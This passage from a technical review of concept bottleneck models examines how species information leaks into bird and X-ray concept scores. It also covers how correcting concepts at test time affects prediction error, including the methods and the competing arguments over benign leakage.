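The next experiment varied how much of the image each concept score could depend on. A standard network such as ResNet50 can use almost the whole photograph to score wing colour, whereas a BagNet computes each feature from one small square patch. The largest patch here, 33 by 33 pixels, covers about 2% of the image. Saralajew and colleagues trained each network on the class-level concept labels, froze it and fitted a linear probe to its scores. In the last row, they also trained the network on the species labels.

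| Network | Patch width (pixels) | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Almost whole image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 76.2% | 16% |
| BagNet-33, joint training | 33 | 70.6% | 55% |

Using small patches instead of the whole image lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ResNet50's scores comes from outside the local patch. They also note that the remaining 43% species accuracy is near the 37.5% reference value. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the 43% comes from a model trained on class-level labels. The same design trained on per-image labels reached 25%.

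Smaller patches also remove legitimate evidence. Nobody can judge a wing's shape from a square of 9 pixels, so part of the drop from 43% to 16% must come from worse concept predictions. The auditors accept this and add that changing the network may alter more than patch size. They also did not test every combination of settings, and the series has no jointly trained ResNet50, for example. They therefore regard the results as evidence about how species information gets in, not as an exact breakdown of where a model's accuracy comes from.

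The effect of joint training is easier to interpret, because the network and the patches stay the same. Adding the species labels raised the accuracy of species predictions made from the scores by 12 points, but lowered concept accuracy by 20 points.

Information can also enter through the overall size of a network's activations. A standard concept score is the product of two vectors, so it depends on their lengths as well as on the angle between them:

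$$s_i=\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert\cos\theta_i.$$

Here $g(x)$ is the image's feature vector and $w_i$ is the weight vector for concept $i$. In one CBM, the lengths of these vectors accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths at 1, species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%. The model was already weak, so the size of the effect may not carry over to better models, but again concept error barely changed when the content of the scores changed a lot.

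### Which part of the bird affects a score

A concept score that depends on one small patch of an image may still depend on the wrong patch. Margeloiu and colleagues had already made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. Their maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. They warned that saliency methods might not suit concept models. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) suggests that the class-level labels could be responsible for these mismatches.

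The BagNet models allow a more exact test, since each score comes from one known patch. Saralajew and colleagues checked how often that patch was close to the body part named in the concept:

| Part named in the concept | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. The head is a good predictor of the species, and the species determines every class-level label, so training does not discourage this. Per-image labels reduced the problem, which suggests that class-level labels cause much of it. But tails and legs remained hard to locate, perhaps because they are small and the model's grid of patches is coarse. The test covers only concepts that the model correctly predicted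 as present, so it does not show where false positives come from.

A final test works for any model. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes and measured how far the concept's score fell. For BagNet-33, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the average drop was 0.437, compared with about 0.08 for a random area. For the CEM, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the drop was 0.034, compared with 0.017 for a random area. The two models use different networks, scales and image crops, so their drops are not directly comparable. Still, blurring the part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19% of cases, so its predictions clearly responded to changes in the image that barely affected its concept scores.

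Saralajew and colleagues report that in the masking experiments in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), covering part of the bird changed the concept accuracy of two models by at most 3.5 points, whether or not that part was relevant to the concept. Such a small change would be expected if a model infers the concepts from the species, since the rest of the bird is usually enough to identify the species.

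This matters for anyone who wants to correct a model by changing its concept scores. If the score for "curved beak" mostly reflects the species, the label predictor learns to treat it as evidence about the species. But a person who changes the score after looking at the beak is supplying information about the beak. Saralajew and colleagues did not carry out interventions, so their audit shows why corrections might fail, but not how often they do.

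## Intervention experiments: what happens to task error when concepts are corrected

If a model's "curved beak" concept represents a curved beak, correcting a mistake about the beak should usually improve the species prediction. Intervention experiments test this by replacing predicted concepts with their true values and rerunning the label predictor $f$. In the experiments below, a program copies the corrections from the dataset's annotations, so the results show what a person who always agreed with the annotations could achieve.

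### How a correction enters the model

The procedure depends on what $f$ receives. Suppose a model gives "curved beak" a probability of 0.2, but the beak is curved.

| What $f$ receives | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hard concept | 0 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.2 | 1 |
| Logit | −1.4 | A high value from the training data, such as 3 |
| Concept embedding model's vector | 20% "present" vector, 80% "absent" vector | "Present" vector only |

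Correcting a concept is harder when it is represented as a logit, because only an infinite logit corresponds to a probability of 1. Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit to the 95th percentile of that concept's logits across the training images if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent.

This rule works poorly for rare concepts. Suppose a concept is present in a tenth of the photographs. If the model ranks photographs well, the 95th percentile is near the middle of the scores for birds that have the concept, so setting the concept to "present" would lower the score of about half the birds on which the model was already right. If only 10 of the 200 species have the concept, the 95th percentile is close to the border between the scores of birds with the concept and those without it.

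In a concept embedding model (CEM), the correction changes the weights the model uses to mix the concept's two vectors. If the vectors are $(0.8,-0.2)$ for "present" and $(-0.4,0.6)$ for "absent", the input to $f$ changes from $(-0.16,0.44)$ to $(0.8,-0.2)$. The model computes both vectors from the image, so any other information about the bird in the "present" vector still reaches $f$. In an ordinary CBM, a correction replaces the concept's number, which also removes any extra information that number carried.

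### Reading an intervention curve

An intervention curve plots task error against the number of corrected concepts. It starts at the ordinary task error, with no concepts corrected, and ends at the task error of $f$ when every concept has its true value.

In a strict bottleneck, the concept list limits how accurate the model can be after all concepts are corrected. With all 112 bird concepts, that limit is 100%. With only 22, a linear predictor that Marcou and colleagues trained on the true concept values reached 84.9% accuracy. If a model with a linear $f$ clearly exceeds 84.9% after all 22 concepts are corrected, it must be getting information from somewhere else. A flat curve means that $f$ hardly uses the concepts. If error rises with more corrections, $f$ may have relied on extra information that the corrections removed, or it may perform poorly on exact values.

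The order of the corrections also affects the curve. Researchers may correct concepts in random order, in a fixed order, or starting with those the model predicts with the least certainty. In the bird dataset, they usually correct a whole group at once. The 112 concepts form 28 groups, such as wing colour, and one answer ("the wing is black") determines every concept in its group. Curves from different papers are therefore comparable only if the order and grouping match.

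### Corrected X-rays and birds

On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected concepts in a fixed order chosen on validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3. By comparison, the task errors of their uncorrected models, including the black boxes, differed by at most 0.025.

The independent model was slightly worse than the sequential and joint models before any corrections, but it had the lowest error after all ten concepts were corrected. Its label predictor was trained on true concepts, which a full correction provides, while the other two were trained on predicted concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues' oracle, which also predicts severity from ten true concepts, had an RMSE of 0.16, so a fully corrected independent model could have a similar error.

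Most of the corrections came from a single radiologist's readings, and similar networks agree with the consensus grade about as well as an individual radiologist does. Koh and colleagues take this as a hint that a radiologist and a model could together outperform either alone, but say that showing this would require careful studies with people. Another reason for caution is that the data record most signs as absent in people whose knees never reached grade 2, so some corrections reveal part of the grade. A radiologist who looked only at the X-ray might not supply the same values.

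Two further experiments show that task error and concept error do not determine how a model responds to corrected concepts. A joint model with a concept weight of 0.01 had slightly higher task error after correction, because its units matched the named concepts less well. Corrections also helped less when $f$ was a single linear layer instead of a three-layer network, although the two models had similar task and concept errors beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain the second result. One possibility is that severity is not a linear function of the signs. Mistakes in the predicted concepts could hide this, but after correction only the linear layer's own mistakes would remain.

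On the bird photographs, corrections substantially improved accuracy, but a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts. The groups were corrected in random order, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. Koh and colleagues corrected a concept only if the photograph showed the relevant part of the bird. They still call the results optimistic, because they used error-free corrections and assumed that all birds of a species look alike.

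### Accuracy alone and accuracy with help

Corrections also worked best with the independent model on the bird dataset. Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentile rule was partly responsible, since the independent model doesn't need it. They trained another joint model in which a sigmoid turned the logits into probabilities before they reached $f$. This raised task error before any corrections from 19.9% to 22.4%, but it made corrections work better.

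This is a different trade-off from the one between task error and concept error. A model can be more accurate alone or more accurate with help, and the better choice depends on how often help is available. The independent and joint bird models had task errors of 24.0% and 19.9% without corrections. Suppose that after corrections the independent model's error is 10 points lower than the joint model's (an invented figure). If people correct a share $q$ of the photographs, the independent model makes fewer mistakes overall when

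$$10q>4.1(1-q),$$

which means $q$ must be above 29%. A hospital where a radiologist checks every X-ray might therefore choose a different model from a service that labels bird photographs automatically.

### Corrections during training

Including corrections in training can improve how a model responds to them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues do this in the CEM with a method called RandInt. For each training image, RandInt gives each predicted concept probability a chance $p_{\text{int}}$, usually 0.25, of being replaced by the true value. When a probability is replaced, the label loss trains only the vector for the concept's true value, but the concept loss still trains both of the concept's vectors.

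On the birds, raising $p_{\text{int}}$ reduced task accuracy slightly when no concepts were corrected, but it made corrections much more effective. Most of the benefit came by about $p_{\text{int}} = 0.25$. On both birds and celebrity faces, the CEM responded strongly to random corrections when trained with RandInt and much more weakly without it.

Corrections had little effect on the hybrid model, which has unnamed units beside its concepts. It was accurate at first, but as the number of corrections grew, even the ordinary CBMs soon became more accurate. RandInt did not improve the hybrid or the ordinary CBMs as it did the CEM, so the CEM's design seems to matter as well as its training.

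### One correction that updates several concepts

Someone who learns that a bird is mainly yellow will also expect it to have a yellow crown. An ordinary CBM changes only the concept that the person corrects. The stochastic CBM of Vandenhirtz and colleagues also updates related concepts, using its estimate of which logits tend to rise and fall together. If a person corrects concept $i$ and its logit becomes $\eta_i'$, the mean logit of concept $j$ becomes

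$$\bar\mu_j=\mu_j+\frac{\Sigma_{ji}}{\Sigma_{ii}}\,(\eta_i'-\mu_i),$$

where $\mu$ contains the original means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix.

The percentile rule can push this update in the wrong direction. If the model already gives "mainly yellow" a logit of 6 and the 95th percentile is 3, confirming that the bird is yellow lowers the logit to 3, and the model then lowers its estimate for "yellow crown" too. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead move the logit in the correct direction as far as a 99% confidence region allows, which is about 2.6 standard deviations for a single concept.

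For example, suppose the mean logits are −1 for "mainly yellow" and −0.5 for "yellow crown", with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.6. Correcting "mainly yellow" raises its logit by 2.6, to about 1.6. The logit for "yellow crown" then rises by 0.6 × 2.6, to about 1.06, which raises the probability of a yellow crown from 38% to roughly 74%.

In experiments on synthetic data, birds and CIFAR-10, concept accuracy rose much faster with each correction in this model than in the others. Label accuracy also improved faster, especially after only a few corrections. These experiments began with the concepts whose probabilities were closest to 0.5. This worked much better than a random order on the bird data, but it leaves confident mistakes until late.

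Havasi and colleagues' model, which predicts concepts one after another, matched or beat the stochastic CBM only when nearly all the concepts had been corrected. It also took 15 times as long to make predictions on the bird images. The CEM responded poorly to corrections, but Vandenhirtz and colleagues had trained it without RandInt, so their result does not show how the full method would compare. On CIFAR-10, the "true" concept values came from CLIP, so the experiment measured the benefit of correcting concepts to match CLIP's labels rather than a person's.

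Marcou and colleagues extend the covariance matrix to a set of unnamed units, so a correction can update them too. With 22 bird concepts, their model was more accurate than the CEM after a few corrections, but the CEM was slightly more accurate after many. On AwA2, the first corrections slightly lowered the average concept AUC. Their method uses the percentile rule, so some corrections may have moved related concepts in the wrong direction.

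### Mistaken correctors and unfamiliar images

People make mistakes when they correct concepts, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues simulated this by setting random concepts to the wrong value. Ordinary CBMs quickly lost accuracy, while the CEM's accuracy fell only after a few mistakes. The hybrid's accuracy hardly changed, but this is not an advantage, because correct values hardly changed it either.

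The bird labels suggest that such mistakes could be common. In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, the crowdworkers' original annotations disagreed with the class-level labels about 18% of the time, compared with 3% to 5% for many published models. A person who answered as the crowdworkers did could therefore introduce more disagreements than they removed, unless they corrected only concepts that looked clearly wrong. Some of these answers would accurately describe an unusual bird but could still mislead a label predictor that had learned what is typical of each species.

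People may also be unsure about the concepts they correct. According to Vandenhirtz and colleagues, *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Barker and colleagues, 2023) explores the advantages of accounting for this uncertainty. A birder who is 70% sure of a curved beak could set the probability to 0.7 instead of 1, and a CEM would mix its vectors in that proportion. An independent CBM can also accept 0.7, but its label predictor has learned only from 0s and 1s.

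Corrections can be less effective on images unlike the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga, lead author of *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), cites the paper as evidence that leakage may severely weaken interventions on such images. This may be because a CEM still uses vectors computed from the image after every concept has been corrected, so an unfamiliar background could continue to distort its prediction. A strict CBM's prediction no longer depends on the image at that point.

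### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga nevertheless argues that models should keep some extra information, because concept lists are usually incomplete. His main example is the hybrid with 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed units, described in the section on embeddings and side channels. It reached 73.3% task accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independent CBM, and had nearly the same concept AUC. He considers such a large loss of accuracy impractical, even for the sake of a more interpretable model.

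Benign leakage has to meet the two conditions described in that section. *Sufficiency* means that the extra information $R$ supplies what the concepts lack. *Localization* means that information about each concept stays in the part of its representation that a correction replaces. If $\bar C_i$ is this part for concept $i$ and $R_i$ is the rest of its representation, localization requires

$$I\big(\bar C_i;Y\mid \hat C_{-i},R_i\big)\approx I\big(C_i;Y\mid C_{-i}\big),$$

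where $-i$ stands for all the other concepts. The replaceable part must add as much information about the label as the true concept would. If the unnamed units contained a second copy of "curved beak", the replaceable part would add almost nothing, so the left-hand side would be near zero. Correcting the beak would then leave the old value in the other copy.

The loss that Espinosa Zarlenga adds to encourage benign leakage is the label loss with every concept set to its true value:

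$$L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(C,R);Y\big)\big].$$

If $L_Y$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $f$ is flexible enough, the lowest value this loss can reach for a given $R$ is

$$H(Y\mid C,R)=H(Y\mid C)-I(Y;R\mid C).$$

The network cannot change $H(Y\mid C)$, so it can lower the loss only by increasing $I(Y;R\mid C)$, which sufficiency requires. Independent training is the limiting case as the weight on this loss goes to infinity.

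The proof assumes localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that networks will achieve it because they tend to learn simple solutions. If $f$ already receives the true beak shape, encoding the beak again elsewhere is unnecessary. One experiment supports this hypothesis. He took a network with no concept loss, assigned 22 of its neurons to the bird concepts, and replaced their outputs with true concept values when calculating the added loss. The neurons came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 80.79%, where chance is 50%, and the network responded to corrections.

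Corrections did not improve the hybrid's accuracy until the loss was added. Accuracy then rose steeply with corrections, and after several it was higher than the independent CBM's accuracy after all of them. The loss also made CEMs trained without RandInt respond to corrections. When the bird concepts were complete, corrections helped every leaky model tested even without the added loss, though some only slightly. Leakage therefore harms interventions most when the concept list is incomplete.

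Marcou and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of unnamed units. With 20 units, their model responded to corrections even without the added loss, though less strongly. With 500 units and no added loss, corrections barely changed accuracy. Adding the loss restored the response, and the curves for the two sizes were then similar. With 20 units, accuracy after full correction was above 90%, higher than the 84.9% a linear predictor could reach from the true concepts alone. Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author, so this is not an independent test.

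He also reports similar trends on four other tasks, but one of them, the scene dataset SUN, shows a weakness in the method. SUN has 717 classes and only about 20 images per class, so the unnamed units could memorise the training images. If these units fit every training label by themselves, the added loss is near zero and does little to make $f$ use the concepts. To prevent this, he also tested models that switched off 75% of the unnamed units at random during training.

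Ordinary joint CBMs do not fully benefit from the loss either, because correcting a concept overwrites any useful information in its value. On AwA2 with nine concepts, these models became more accurate than independent CBMs before correction, but the first corrections lowered their accuracy.

Espinosa Zarlenga also points to the similar concept weights described earlier, and adds that a partial explanation is still useful. He argues that when the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. An incomplete list may indeed fail to explain the correct label, which may depend on missing concepts. But in a strict CBM with hard concepts, the values passed to $f$ fully explain the model's own prediction, even when it is wrong.

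### What a good curve can hide

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* argues that a poor response to concept corrections indicates leakage, but a good response does not rule it out. In its experiments, some concept embedding models (CEMs) with severe leakage matched the accuracy of a predictor trained on true concepts once all their concepts were corrected. This can happen because correcting a concept only selects one of two vectors, and both can contain information about the label.

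The paper also describes *alignment leakage*, a side effect of including corrections in training. An accurate correction gives $f$ the vector that matches the concept's true value, so training can put more information about the label into that vector than into the other one. Corrections would then improve accuracy partly by selecting the more informative vector. The paper reports this difference on the birds and on a synthetic dataset, where it was larger with more concept supervision and more frequent corrections during training. The difference did not appear on dSprites, Shapes3D or a set of skin-lesion images, so alignment leakage can't explain every case in which corrections improve accuracy.

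Some difference between the vectors is also natural, because for a straight-beaked bird, the "curved beak" vector has no correct species to encode. The CEM's tolerance of wrong corrections is clearer evidence that the vectors carry extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the wrong vectors still contain information that helps $f$ predict the label.

The two sides' findings are compatible. Espinosa Zarlenga shows that leakage does not necessarily prevent effective corrections, and that a model can gain a lot of accuracy without losing concept accuracy. His curves are weaker evidence that the model reasons as its concepts suggest, because the added loss directly trains the model for the conditions at the right end of the curve. He also doesn't measure localization itself, because the mutual information is too hard to estimate. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based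 Models* shows that a good curve doesn't prove a CEM is free of leakage, but it doesn't show that this leakage makes the CEM's labels less accurate.

Whether the remaining leakage matters depends on what people need from the model. A birder who wants the right species can judge the model by its accuracy before and after corrections. The paper also gives a harder, medical example, in which a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model encodes signs of spread in its concept values, a doctor who corrects the tumour grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. The model might still give better recommendations on average after corrections, but the doctor could not tell from the concepts why a particular recommendation had changed.
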